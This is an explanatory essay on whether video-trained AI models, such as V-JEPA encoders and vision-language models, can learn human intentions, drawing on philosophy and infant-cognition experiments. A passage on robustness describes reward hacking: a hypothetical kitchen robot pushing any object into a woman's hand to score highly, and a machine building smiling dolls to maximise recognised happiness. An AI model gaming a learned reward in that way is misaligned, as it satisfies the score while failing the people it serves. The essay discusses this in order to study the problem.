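# Can learning from video give AI models a robust grasp of human intentions?

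## What it would mean for a model to grasp intentions from video

Intention recognition means working out what people are trying to do by watching what they do. Infants can do a simple version of this before their first birthday. AI researchers want machines to do it too, partly so that robots and assistants can help people without detailed instructions, and partly because a system that understood people's aims might learn from them what people care about. Video is the obvious training material because it is plentiful and much of it shows people acting on purpose. Whether models can learn enough from it is an open question, and the answer depends heavily on what counts as grasping an intention.

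A five-second clip might show a woman in a kitchen rising onto her toes, stretching an arm towards a can on the top shelf, brushing the edge of the shelf with her fingertips and coming back down with nothing. Almost any adult would say that she wanted the can, even though no frame shows her getting it.

### From movement to value

The camera records only her movements as she lifts her heels, extends her arm and then lowers it. A system that tracked only these movements could still be useful, for example for predicting where her hand will be half a second later.

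A goal is the state of the world that she acts to bring about, here the can in her hand. Knowing the goal also lets a model predict what she would do if the circumstances changed. If there were a stool nearby, she would probably climb on it, which is a different movement toward the same goal. Someone easing a stiff shoulder could also make exactly the same movement as her without wanting a can.

An intention adds commitment, both to the goal and to a way of reaching it. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of plans that people fill in as they go. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, even a person's strongest desire isn't an intention, because a desire need not commit anyone to act. A person can also reach a goal without doing what she intended, as when she means to walk home by the shortest route, takes a wrong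 turn, and still gets home. Intentions can also exist without any movement, as when someone intends to review a book she hasn't opened yet. Some philosophers deny that an intention is a mental state and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. The planning account is easier to use for judging models because it leaves room for plans that go wrong or haven't started.

A preference ranks options. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe the can contains it. In the second case, Ben carries out his intention to take that can but ends up with something he likes less. To know Ben's preference, an observer therefore has to know what he believes. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the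 ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to people.

A value is what a person cares about across situations and would endorse on reflection. De Font-Reaulx's smoker prefers to smoke only because of a false belief that it does little harm. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that people who have lived with deprivation may come to want little because they have concluded that they can't hope for more. Their preferences are a bad guide to what they would want under better conditions. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more generally that people construct preferences out of values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence about values and shouldn't themselves be the target of alignment. The clip doesn't show whether the woman in the kitchen prefers beans to chickpeas, or whether she values her children eating before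 they go out.

Researchers don't use "value", "desire" and "preference" consistently. De Font-Reaulx invites readers to replace "value" with "desire" or "preference", while Gabriel reserves "value" for what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. So when a paper reports that a model learned someone's values, the model may have learned something closer to how that person ranks options.

### Why value learning needs an account of what people are trying to do

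Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of programming its aims by hand. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, compares it to recognising cats in a video, which engineers can train a system to do even though nobody can write down a formal rule for it. The evidence may be speech, text or behaviour. For behaviour, the standard method is inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) that would make sense of what people did. As de Font-Reaulx notes, this method assumes that people act effectively to get what they want. That assumption is false in the kitchen clip. A system that treated the outcome as the woman's goal would conclude that she likes touching shelves. To do better, it has to work out that she was trying to get the can and failed.

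Copying her wouldn't help either. *What is ambitious value learning?* points out that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that had learned what people care about could do better for them than they do for themselves. A robot that imitates her reach also misses the can, while one that has inferred her goal can hand it down. After inferring the goal, a system would still have to learn her values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides that task into identifying which values bear on a decision and estimating how a person ranks them. Both steps are hard because the same behaviour fits many values, and when the evidence is behaviour, neither can get far if the system has misread what the person was doing.

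Value learning also requires more than understanding intentions. Soares observes that people can learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction without deciding that contraception is wrong. Similarly, a machine could know exactly what its operators intend but have no tendency to pursue it.

### Three kinds of model

Video encoders learn from video alone. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes one that Meta trained on more than a million hours of unlabeled footage by having it predict hidden parts of clips. Such an encoder learns no language, so it can't output a description of anything it has learned about reaching from the footage.

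Conversely, language models trained only on text have never processed a picture of a shelf, but their training data contains many sentences in which people reach for things, miss, and fetch a chair.

Vision-language models combine the two, so a person can show one the clip and ask what the woman wants. *V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes the usual way to build one. Engineers take a visual encoder, add a small network (the bridge) that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model accepts, and train the combination on captions and question-answer pairs. In many of these models, the encoder itself learned by matching images to captions, so text has shaped the visual part as well.

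A vision-language model could give the right answer about the kitchen clip without using the video, so a right answer doesn't show that video taught it anything about intentions. In *Watch Before You Answer*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave leading models the questions and answer options from three popular video benchmarks, but not the videos. On one of them, VideoMME, random choice scores 25%, while GPT-5 scored 48.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models can answer 40 to 60% of such questions from text alone. That is somewhat too high, because some of those answers are lucky guesses. If the models pick at random whenever they have no clue, the two scores correspond to about 31% and 44% of the questions, which is still a lot. One of their examples asks in which direction a person is pouring cooking oil, and the options are into the sink, onto the floor,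 onto the counter and into the wok. A model that already knows why people pour oil can answer this without the video.

Testing a model without the video reveals only part of the problem. Even a model that needs the frames may use them only to detect that an arm went up and a can stayed where it was, then infer "she wants the can" entirely from what it learned from text. In that case, it would have learned nothing about intentions from video. To find out, researchers need to compare the model with an encoder trained without text, or compare vision-language models that differ only in their encoder. Kim and colleagues made a comparison close to the second kind, using three-choice questions about the speed of events. After the same extra training, a model with a V-JEPA encoder reached 98.7%, and one with SigLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, reached 55.7%. So the encoder can matter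 a great deal, though speed is much easier to define than a goal.

### Embeddings, probes and surprise

Since an encoder can't answer questions, researchers need other ways to find out what it has learned. They start from the embedding, the long list of numbers that the encoder outputs to represent a clip. V-JEPA 2 cuts a video into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels over two frames and produces numbers for each block, but nobody decided in advance what any of those numbers should represent.

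A linear probe tests what information an encoder's embeddings make easily available. The researcher keeps the encoder fixed and fits a very simple classifier that multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. If the classifier can learn to tell "reaching for an object" from "stretching" and does well on new clips, the embeddings contain something that distinguishes the two. Results can differ sharply from one property to another. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, probed a version of V-JEPA 2 on simulated physical events. The probe identified which of four visual appearances a clip had about 98% of the time, but it told possible events from impossible ones only about 58% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

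A good probe score also doesn't show whether the rest of the system uses the information. Using a linear probe, Kim and colleagues recovered speed from frozen V-JEPA embeddings with 87% accuracy and from the output of the bridge with 84%, but the complete vision-language model scored 33.7% on the same items, which is chance. The information had reached the language model, but training on captions and ordinary questions hadn't required the model to use it. When they added clips altered so that only the change in motion determined the answer, the score rose to 92.8%. With a more elaborate probe, such as the four-layer one in *V-JEPA 2*, it is also harder to tell how much of a good result comes from the encoder and how much from the probe.

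The violation-of-expectation method comes from research on infants. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, describe the 1985 experiment that established it. Infants of five and a half months watched a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. An experimenter then put a box in its path. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and in the other it swung all the way through the space where the box should have been. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, which suggests that they expected the box to still be there. The difference disappeared when the box stood out of the screen's path, which counts against the simpler explanation that infants just like watching a bigger swing. Psychologists test expectations about people in the same way. Paulus (2022) argues that the method rests on too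 many questionable assumptions and that the field should drop it, while Margoni and colleagues defend it, provided that researchers check simpler explanations each time.

For video models, prediction error takes the place of looking time. The model receives the start of a clip and predicts the embedding of what comes next, and the researcher measures how far off it was. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, give the usual score for a matched pair of clips:

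S = E(impossible) − E(possible)

E is the average prediction error, and a positive S counts as a correct response. "Surprise" is only a label for this number and doesn't imply experience. The average can mislead. Xu and Cai trained an encoder on footage from head-mounted cameras worn by young children. Early in training, the score for the whole clip disagreed with the score for the place and time of the violation on 43 of 150 pairs.

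Hristov and colleagues found a more basic fault when they rendered a falling ball above either a solid platform or a hole. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell, both over the platform, where a ball should stop, and over the hole, where stopping is impossible. The error depended on the motion, not on whether the event made physical sense. Tests of intention can have the same fault. If a person takes a pointless detour to reach a cup, a model might produce a higher error only because the detour contains more movement than a straight reach.

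### Four tests of robustness

"Robust" can mean several things here, and a model could do well on one of them and badly on the rest. Four matter most.

A robust grasp of intentions should hold in unfamiliar scenes. Soares retells an old parable about a classifier that seemed to detect tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on photographs held back from training but failed on new ones. The original pictures with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, and the classifier had learned brightness. Hristov and colleagues ran a similar check on prediction error, choosing a threshold on one set of rendered scenes and applying it to others. It told possible from impossible events with 53.9% accuracy, barely above chance, and wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible events as impossible. The change of scenes probably didn't cause the failure, since the error followed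 the ball's motion whether there was a platform or a hole beneath it. For the kitchen clip, the test is to change the room, the person, the camera angle and the object, and see whether the model still identifies the goal.

A grasp of intentions should also hold up when actions fail or mislead. A model that has learned only which outcomes usually follow which movements will handle successful reaches but do badly when the woman comes down empty-handed. A better model would predict that she looks for a stool. Ben's anchovies are another such case, as are feints and pretending.

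A model's grasp of intentions shouldn't depend on accompanying text. The minimum check is to run a benchmark with the video removed. *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026) passes, at least with the one small language model tried, which scored 23.8% where chance is 25%. Some models could answer most of the questions in *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), which are about filmed dementia care, without seeing the video. The four that did best this way scored between 82% and 85%, and adding the video improved none of them by more than 0.3 points. On whether the carer had responded appropriately, which only the film could settle, one of the four scored 50% from text alone, which is chance. A stricter check uses two clips with the same question and opposite answers. Kim and colleagues play a clip of someone closing a rice cooker forwards and then backwards and ask what the person is doing, so a model can't work out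 the answer from the wording.

The hardest requirement is that the model stays accurate when another AI is optimised against it, meaning that the AI searches for whatever the model scores highly. Soares discusses a proposal to train a recogniser of human happiness from faces and voices, then build a machine that produces as much recognised happiness as it can. Even if the recogniser were right about every ordinary face, the machine would do best by making cheap animatronic dolls that smile. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which the score keeps rising as optimisation gets stronger, while real quality stalls and then declines. *CriticHack* (2026) tests visual reward models for this problem while a robot's behaviour is being optimised against them. Suppose a kitchen robot earned reward whenever an intention model judged that the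 woman had got what she was reaching for. The robot might discover that pushing any object into her raised hand earns as much reward as fetching the can. A model that only labels home videos doesn't have to meet this requirement, but one used for value learning does, because an AI that acts on inferred values searches for outcomes that score well by them, including outcomes that no training video contains.

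## What infants infer from watching people act

Infants can't say what they think a person wants, so most experiments on how they understand actions measure looking time, as the drawbridge study did. Once an infant loses interest in an event, the experimenter changes one thing about it and checks whether the interest returns.

### Objects as goals

Amanda Woodward published the best-known of these experiments in 1998. Infants watched a person reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a bear on the left. The experimenter then swapped the toys, so the person could either reach left as before and get the other toy, or reach right and get the bear. According to Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015), infants' interest revived when the person reached for the new toy in the old place, but not when she reached for the old toy in its new place.

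An infant who had only memorised the arm's path would have shown the opposite pattern, because the reach to the left repeated the familiar movement exactly. Woodward's first study tested nine-month-olds. *Will any doll do?* (Spaepen and Spelke, 2007) puts the youngest age at which infants see a reach as goal-directed at five months. Other researchers have extended the design to people who pick the toy up and to whole figures that move towards an object.

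Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, points out that the infants may simply have linked the hand with the bear, without thinking that the hand moved in order to get it. Woodward has answered a simpler objection, that touching a toy repeatedly just draws attention to it. Infants respond differently when whatever is reaching shows signs of being animate, which attention to the toy alone wouldn't explain. But this doesn't fully answer Csibra's point, because an infant could associate a living person with a bear and still have no notion of means and ends. The design also can't show whether the infant thinks the person wants this particular bear or any bear.

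### Efficient means

Experimenters can test whether infants see an action as a means to a goal by making the action unnecessary and checking whether they notice. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) did this in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a ball jumped over an obstacle and came to rest next to another ball. They then removed the obstacle and showed the ball making the same jump in one test event and going straight across in the other. Infants looked longer at the jump, even though they had just watched that movement many times and had never seen the straight path. Csibra, who worked on the study, reports the same result for nine-month-olds.

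A control group first saw the ball jump while the obstacle stood behind it, blocking nothing. When these infants saw the same two test events, they did not look longer at the jump. So the infants' reactions depended on whether the original jump had served a purpose, not just on an attraction to jumping balls.

Csibra explains these findings with what he and Gergely call the teleological stance. An observer who takes this stance expects an action to be an efficient way of reaching an end state in the physical surroundings. Someone who knows any two of the action, the surroundings and the end state can then work out the third. An observer can predict the route from the goal and the layout of the room, or infer the goal from the route and the layout. An odd detour towards a known goal suggests an obstacle that the observer can't see.

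Infants apply the same standard to real hands. In a study by Woodward and Jessica Sommerville that Csibra describes, 12-month-olds watched someone touch one of two transparent boxes, open it and take out the toy inside. The experimenters then swapped the toys between the boxes. Infants looked longer when the hand returned to the familiar box, which no longer held the toy the person had been taking. For another group, the toys had always been in front of the boxes, so opening a box had never been a way to get one. These infants formed no clear expectation about which box the hand would touch.

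Imitation studies give similar results without relying on looking time. In a study by Andrew Meltzoff, most 14-month-olds who saw an adult switch on a light by touching it with his forehead did the same a week later. Gergely and colleagues repeated this in 2002 with an adult holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands, and only a minority of the infants used their heads. The natural interpretation is that the others understood she used her head because her hands were occupied, and used their own hands because they were free. This comes close to grasping an intention, in the sense of a chosen way of reaching a goal, although an infant might manage it just by working out which movements the situation allowed.

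### Failed attempts

In all these experiments, except in some control conditions, the infants saw the action succeed. In the kitchen clip, the woman never gets the can, so an observer has to infer a goal that the video never shows being achieved. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) tested this kind of inference with 40 toddlers aged 18 months and five objects built for the experiment. The objects included a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard, a box with a buzzer that a stick could set off, and a loop that fitted over a prong.

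Ten toddlers watched an adult complete the intended action with each object. Ten others watched the adult try and fail three times, for example by letting the loop drop just to the left of the prong, then just to the right, then below it. The adult didn't talk about the failures or make a face. A third group saw the adult handle the objects for the same length of time without trying to achieve anything, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each toddler then had 20 seconds with each object.

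The toddlers who had seen only failures produced an average of 4.0 of the five intended acts, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen successes and 1.0 and 1.2 for the two control groups. The toddlers who had seen failures didn't find the acts by fumbling. They took about five seconds on average, compared with four for those who had seen successes, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

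The failed attempts might have revealed the solution, whatever the adult intended. For example, a loop that keeps falling next to a prong draws attention to the prong. Meltzoff's second experiment addresses this for the dumbbell. Thirty toddlers watched a person's hands slip off the ends, and thirty watched a mechanical device with pincers make closely matched movements. Of those who saw the person, 60% went on to pull the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who saw the machine. Both groups watched attentively and neither seemed frightened. So the movements alone weren't enough to explain the toddlers' success. But no group saw the machine succeed, so toddlers may just be less inclined to copy machines.

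This ability seems to develop later than the others. According to Csibra, 12-month-olds fail Meltzoff's task. He suspects the task is too hard for them because they have to disregard the outcome they saw and replace it with another. Csibra and colleagues therefore made an animation in which a large ball chased a small one and went around a barrier when the small one slipped through a gap. The infants never saw the large ball catch the small one. When the experimenters widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. They also looked longer if the small ball stopped and the large one went past it. So 12-month-olds can probably infer a goal they never see achieved, at least when the chase is still going on and they don't have to disregard a failure.

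### Effort and preference

An observer may know what someone wants but not how much they want it. One clue is how much trouble the person will go to. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues tested whether infants use this clue. In the first of three experiments, 24 infants watched an animated character face barriers on the way to each of two other characters, here a square and a triangle. It jumped a low barrier to reach the square but turned back at a medium one. It jumped a medium barrier to reach the triangle but turned back at a high one. Then the barriers disappeared and the character stood between the square and the triangle, free to go to either.

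The character had approached and given up on each target equally often, and all its jumps had lasted the same time, so only its effort differed between the two. Infants looked for 28.4 seconds on average when the character chose the square and 21.8 when it chose the triangle, as if they had expected it to prefer the triangle, which it had worked harder for.

Higher barriers also mean longer and faster jumps, so the infants might have been responding to distance or speed. A second experiment with 24 infants controlled for both by using ramps of different steepness. A third, with 32 infants, used gaps of different widths, so the character faced no obstacle and didn't have to go higher for the target it preferred. The averages were 30.9 and 27.1 seconds with the ramps, and 23.1 and 17.5 seconds with the gaps. A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if infants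 had no expectation, and researchers usually treat values below .05 as significant. The p-values for the three experiments were .019, .015 and .018. Liu and colleagues halved the last two by counting only differences in the direction they had predicted. Doubling them gives .030 and .036, which are still below .05.

Impressively, the result held across three displays with little in common. Liu and colleagues propose that infants weigh the reward of a goal against the cost of reaching it, a calculation that researchers can also express as a formal model. The experiments cover only physical effort, and whether infants make the same inference from risk or mental effort is unknown. The infants also saw only a few minutes of action and learned only which of two targets one character preferred, which is a ranking of options and not yet a value.

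### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

These experiments used different displays and tested infants of different ages, so their results are hard to compare and the whole set is hard to run on a machine. To address this, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines* (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested 11-month-olds on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), six tasks in a single format. The videos are silent animations, seen from above, of simple shapes without eyes or limbs moving around a grid. In each task, the infant sees eight videos that set up an expectation and then two test videos, one that fits it and one that breaks it. The video that breaks it looks more like the first eight, so longer looking at it can't be a response to visual novelty.

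| Task | What the infant sees first | Event that should surprise | Result in the larger experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-Directed | An agent keeps going to the same one of two objects | The objects swap places and the agent goes to the other object | Longer looking (p = .049) |
| Multi-Agent | An agent keeps going to the same object in changing layouts | The same agent, rather than a new one, goes to the other object | No reliable difference (p = .071, in the wrong direction) |
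| Inaccessible-Goal | An agent keeps going to the same object in changing layouts | The agent goes to the other object although its usual one is within reach | No reliable difference (p = .891) |
| Efficient-Agent | An agent takes an efficient route around obstacles | The obstacles go or change, and the agent keeps to the old, roundabout path | Longer looking (p = .008) |
| Inefficient-Agent | An agent takes the same roundabout paths with nothing in the way | The layout changes and the agent still takes a roundabout path | No reliable difference (p = .119) |
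| Instrumental-Action | An agent fetches a key, removes a barrier with it and goes to an object | The agent fetches the key although no barrier blocks the object | No reliable difference (p = .853) |

The infants took part from home over Zoom. Parents kept their own eyes shut, and an experimenter who didn't know which video was playing recorded when each infant looked away. A second person recoded a quarter of the sessions from the infants who finished all six tasks, and the two agreed almost perfectly.

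A first experiment with 26 infants used only the Goal-Directed and Efficient-Agent tasks, and infants showed the predicted surprise on both (p = .040 and p = .016). The statistic reported for the efficiency task, F = 2.60, would give a p-value of about .12, not .016. It was most likely a t statistic mislabeled as an F, which would match the reported p-value. The discrepancy matters less because the larger experiment found the effect again, with a test statistic and p-value that agree. Stojnić and colleagues had registered the larger experiment's design and analysis in advance. In it, 58 infants completed 288 sessions, with 47 to 49 contributing to each task and 32 finishing all six.

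Running six tests raises the chance that at least one result is a fluke. The usual strict correction lowers the threshold from .05 to about .0083, which the efficiency result just meets and the goal result doesn't. Still, the goal result is more credible than its p-value of .049 alone would suggest, because the same effect had appeared in the first experiment and in Woodward's work with live reaches. The infants could also interpret a maze of coloured blocks seen from above, even though they had probably never looked down on one before.

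For three of the other four tasks, Stojnić and colleagues suggest why infants might have shown no effect. In the Multi-Agent task, the new agent first appeared in the video meant to be unsurprising, so infants may have stared at it because it was new. In the Inaccessible-Goal task, the obstacles moved between the first videos and the test, so infants may have thought the agent was in a new place. In the Instrumental-Action task, they may not have understood what the key did. These explanations are sensible, but nobody had yet tested them on BIB. Earlier experiments had found related abilities at similar ages with more familiar materials, such as the toys in boxes, so a null result on BIB is weak evidence that infants lack the ability.

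In the Inefficient-Agent task, infants didn't look reliably longer when an agent that had wandered about for no reason went on wandering. Stojnić and colleagues still conclude that infants expect efficiency by default, even from such an agent. They argue that if infants expected efficiency only from agents that had already behaved efficiently, the difference in looking time should have been bigger in the Efficient-Agent task than in the Inefficient-Agent task. They found no evidence that it was (p = .484). They also draw on an earlier finding by Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke that infants expect efficiency from a previously inefficient agent once a new obstacle appears.

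They are right that a significant result on one task and a non-significant result on the other don't show that the tasks differ. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. The published statistics imply that the effect for the inefficient agent was a little over half the size of the effect for the efficient one, and a study would need several hundred infants per task to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size. The older evidence is also mixed. In the control condition of the jumping-ball study, infants who had seen pointless jumps didn't later expect efficient action. Stojnić and colleagues allow that the changing layouts may have prompted the default expectation only weakly, or only in some infants. So 11-month-olds expect an agent that has behaved efficiently to keep doing so when the obstacles change, but it is still unclear whether they expect efficiency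 from every agent. The question matters because a default expectation of efficiency is one of the two main respects in which the paper finds neural networks falling short of infants.

### How far to trust looking times

Most of these studies are small. Meltzoff's groups had ten toddlers each and Liu's experiments had 24 to 32 infants. Many of the p-values fall between .01 and .05, where a single result is easy to overturn. The findings on objects and on efficiency are credible because different laboratories have found them again, using hands, balls and shapes on a grid.

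Repetition doesn't settle what longer looking means, though, and psychologists still disagree about whether the method is sound. In *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, Liu, Lydic and colleagues (2024) scanned 49 adults while they watched clips of the kind made for infants. Some clips showed an agent switching goals or taking a needless detour, and others showed an object breaking a physical rule, for example by passing through something solid. If surprising clips hold attention just because they look different, brain areas that handle early vision should respond more to them, but they didn't. Regions in the frontal and parietal cortex that become active during many kinds of demanding task did respond more, whether the surprise involved an agent's actions or an object's behavior.

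This counts against the idea that surprise at a detour is only a reaction to unusual motion, at least in adults. But the evidence is weaker than the p-values alone would indicate. The study also reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a model with the effect and a model without it. In the second, larger experiment, the Bayes factor was 1.36 for the frontal region, which barely favours an effect, and 0.21 for the parietal region, which favours no effect by nearly five to one.

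The scans also showed a signal specific to physical surprise in the left supramarginal gyrus, but no consistent equivalent for surprise about people. A region that processes other people's actions responded more to clips about agents than to clips about objects, whether or not the agents did anything odd. The adults may therefore have noticed the odd behaviour through general attention, or the scans may not have detected a more specific signal. Either way, if a video model's prediction error rises and falls with infants' looking times, that alone doesn't show that the same kind of process produces both.

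Long looks come after the event, so they may reflect an infant making sense of what happened rather than a failed prediction. Checking where infants look before the hand moves is a stricter test, and the results are mixed. Ganglmayer (2019) notes that one widely noticed study found 11-month-olds looking ahead to the object a hand had grasped before, even after that object had changed places, while other studies found this only in older children.

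### Helpers and false beliefs

Two more ambitious claims have held up less well when other laboratories tested them. One is that infants judge people by how they treat the goals of others. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a puppet that struggled to climb a hill, a second that pushed it up and a third that pushed it down. Most of the infants reached for the helper. Critics replied that the climber bounced at the top after being helped, so infants may have chosen the helper because they associated it with bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested the two explanations against each other and argued that infants prefer helpers when the climber gazes towards its goal.

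Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the hill study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants chose the helper, as expected by chance. A sample this small could miss a true preference of 60 or 65%, but probably not a much stronger one. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice without success to replicate a related puppet study, in which 75% of nine-month-olds had picked a puppet that helped another open a box. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), a study coordinated across many laboratories, also failed to replicate the preference for helpers.

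In 2026, however, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported that infants did look more at helpers in a third kind of show, in which one puppet returns another's lost ball. It suggests that earlier studies failed to find the preference because the ball show may produce a larger effect, and looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach. That is plausible, but it also means that the preference depends on the show and the measure. This has limited bearing on whether infants understand intentions, since an infant could know that the climber wants to get to the top and not care who helps.

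Failures to replicate the other claim, that two-year-olds expect people to act on outdated beliefs, have more direct consequences. In a much-cited 2007 study, Victoria Southgate, Atsushi Senju and Gergely Csibra showed 25-month-olds a person who didn't know that an object had moved, and tracked which of two doors the children looked at before the person reached. The children seemed to expect the person to reach where they mistakenly thought the object was. Later attempts to replicate this result have mostly failed. In *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, neither of two groups of children looked reliably to the door that fitted the person's false belief, and on one measure the 25-month-olds favoured the other door.

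In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), who included two of the original researchers, tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months in two laboratories, keeping as close as they could to the original videos and procedure. They found no evidence that the children anticipated the person's action. Only about half of the children looked to the place where the person was about to act. If children don't make predictions in this task, it can't reveal whether their predictions take beliefs into account. The failed replication therefore removes one of the main reasons for thinking that toddlers understand false beliefs, though it doesn't show that they don't. Such an understanding matters for inferring intentions because an observer who ignores beliefs can't make sense of Ben, who picks up anchovies because he thinks the can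 holds tuna.

### From goals to values and reasons

The experiments are good evidence that infants treat objects as the goals of actions and expect people to reach them efficiently. The evidence that infants can rank an agent's preferences by how hard it works to reach each goal is promising but comes from fewer studies. By 18 months, toddlers can also tell what someone was trying to do when the attempt fails.

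Values have to hold across situations, and there is little evidence that infants attribute anything that lasting to people. On BIB, infants showed no sign of expecting an agent to keep the same goal when the obstacles were rearranged. The 2026 study of helpers found only mixed evidence that 11-month-olds can form a view of someone who sometimes helps and sometimes hinders. Even when infants expect a helper to help again, they may not be attributing a lasting concern for others. Another 2026 paper, *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, considers whether infants infer that a helper is generally helpful or that the helper cares about this particular individual. As its title indicates, it favors the second explanation. That is a fairly rich inference about what matters to someone, but it concerns only one relationship and falls far short of a set of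 values that someone would endorse on reflection.

Whether infants understand the reasons for an action is more contentious. Some psychologists, such as Renée Baillargeon, hold that infants understand actions in terms of what the agent wants and believes. Csibra argues that none of the evidence on goals requires this. An infant who relates the jump, the obstacle and the landing place can predict the next jump without any idea that the ball wants something. He suggests that during their second year, children begin to combine such expectations with what they know about attention and communication, and so come to think of actions as the product of a mind. Researchers can hardly use looking times to decide between these views, since infants should look longer at the needless detour on either one. An 18-month-old might well hand the can to the woman in the kitchen on either view too, but none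 of these experiments shows that the child would have any idea why she wanted it, or whether she would still want it once she knew what was inside.

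## The case that predicting video is enough

Nine-month-olds already expect a ball to take the straight path once the obstacle has gone, though nobody has explained to them what a goal is. If infants can learn this by watching, perhaps a machine can too. The simplest proposal is to train a network to predict video, without labels or built-in ideas about people, on the theory that it will learn about goals because they help it predict. *V-JEPA 2* sets out the broader ambition that AI should learn to understand the world, and to act in it, largely by observation, citing a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Yann LeCun.

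### The prediction argument

Applied to people, the argument has four steps:

1. What people do next depends on what they are trying to achieve.
2. So a predictor that takes goals into account will make smaller errors on footage of people than one that doesn't.
3. Training changes a predictor in ways that make its errors smaller.
4. So a predictor trained on enough footage of people will come to represent their goals.

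People's actions depend on their goals. The woman in the kitchen will probably look for a stool if she wanted the can, but not if she was only easing a stiff shoulder.

Probability theory makes the link between goals and prediction exact. Suppose a predictor assigns a probability to each thing that could happen next. Then

P(next | past) = Σ P(goal | past) × P(next | past, goal)

where the sum runs over every goal she might have. The left side is what the predictor has to get right. The right side is what an observer would calculate by asking how likely each goal is, given what she has done so far, and what she would do next if she had it. Since the two sides are equal, a perfect predictor has to make the same forecasts as a perfect observer of goals, even if nobody ever labels a goal for it.

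The argument is weakest for real predictors, which are imperfect. Training only reduces average error, and there may be simpler ways to do that than representing goals. A hand's current motion usually predicts roughly where it will be half a second later. Over longer periods, the setting is a strong clue, since people at a sink mostly wash things. Representing goals is worthwhile only if the network must often predict far enough ahead that motion and setting leave a large error. Even a network that forecasts well might not hold information about goals in a form that another system could use.

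### Intention in movement

The argument also depends on footage containing clues about people's goals before they achieve them, and the way people move provides some. In a 2016 study, Andrea Cavallo, Cristina Becchio and colleagues recorded people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour from it. They found that features of the reach, such as the height of the wrist and the opening of the hand, varied with what the person meant to do next. Viewers who saw only the reach, up to the moment the hand closed on the bottle, could tell the two intentions apart better than chance. In earlier work, Becchio and colleagues found similar differences between people who picked up a block to build something with a partner and people who picked it up to compete.

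This supports the prediction argument. Both reaches have the same immediate goal, to grasp the bottle, and differ only in the plan behind it. A network that detected this difference could predict the next few seconds better, so training would favor detecting it.

But the viewers knew that there were only two possibilities, and the experimenters kept almost everything else constant. In a real kitchen, the way people reach also depends on their height, how tired they are and how full the bottle is. Some intentions may leave no trace in movement. The philosopher Pierre Jacob and the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod made this point in 2005 with the example of a surgeon who leads a double life. As Dr Jekyll he operates on anaesthetised patients to cure them, and as Mr Hyde he makes the same cuts on conscious victims because he enjoys their pain. His hand movements don't reveal which man is at work,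 but a video can still show other clues, such as whether the person on the table is awake.

### How V-JEPA learns

V-JEPA is the best-studied attempt to learn about the world by predicting video. In each round of training, the software cuts a clip into small blocks and removes some of them. An encoder turns the remaining blocks into embeddings. A second network, the predictor, receives these embeddings along with markers for the positions of the missing blocks, and guesses the embedding of each missing block. A slowly changing copy of the encoder processes the complete clip and supplies the correct answers. For each missing block, the error is

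| predictor(visible blocks, position) − copy(complete clip) |

Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce this error. The copy's weights are a running average of the encoder's, so training changes them only indirectly. Without this arrangement, the encoder could learn to output the same numbers for every clip, which would make the predictions perfect but the embeddings useless.

V-JEPA predicts embeddings instead of pixels because embeddings can leave out unpredictable, unimportant detail, such as the exact position of each blade of grass. This may help it represent goals, which are more abstract than pixels. It could also hurt, because embeddings can leave out other things that are hard to predict, and these often include what people do next. V-JEPA also makes a single prediction for each block, whereas the formula above accounts for several possibilities. If half of the people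 who can't reach a high shelf fetch a stool and the other half give up, a single prediction can't match both outcomes.

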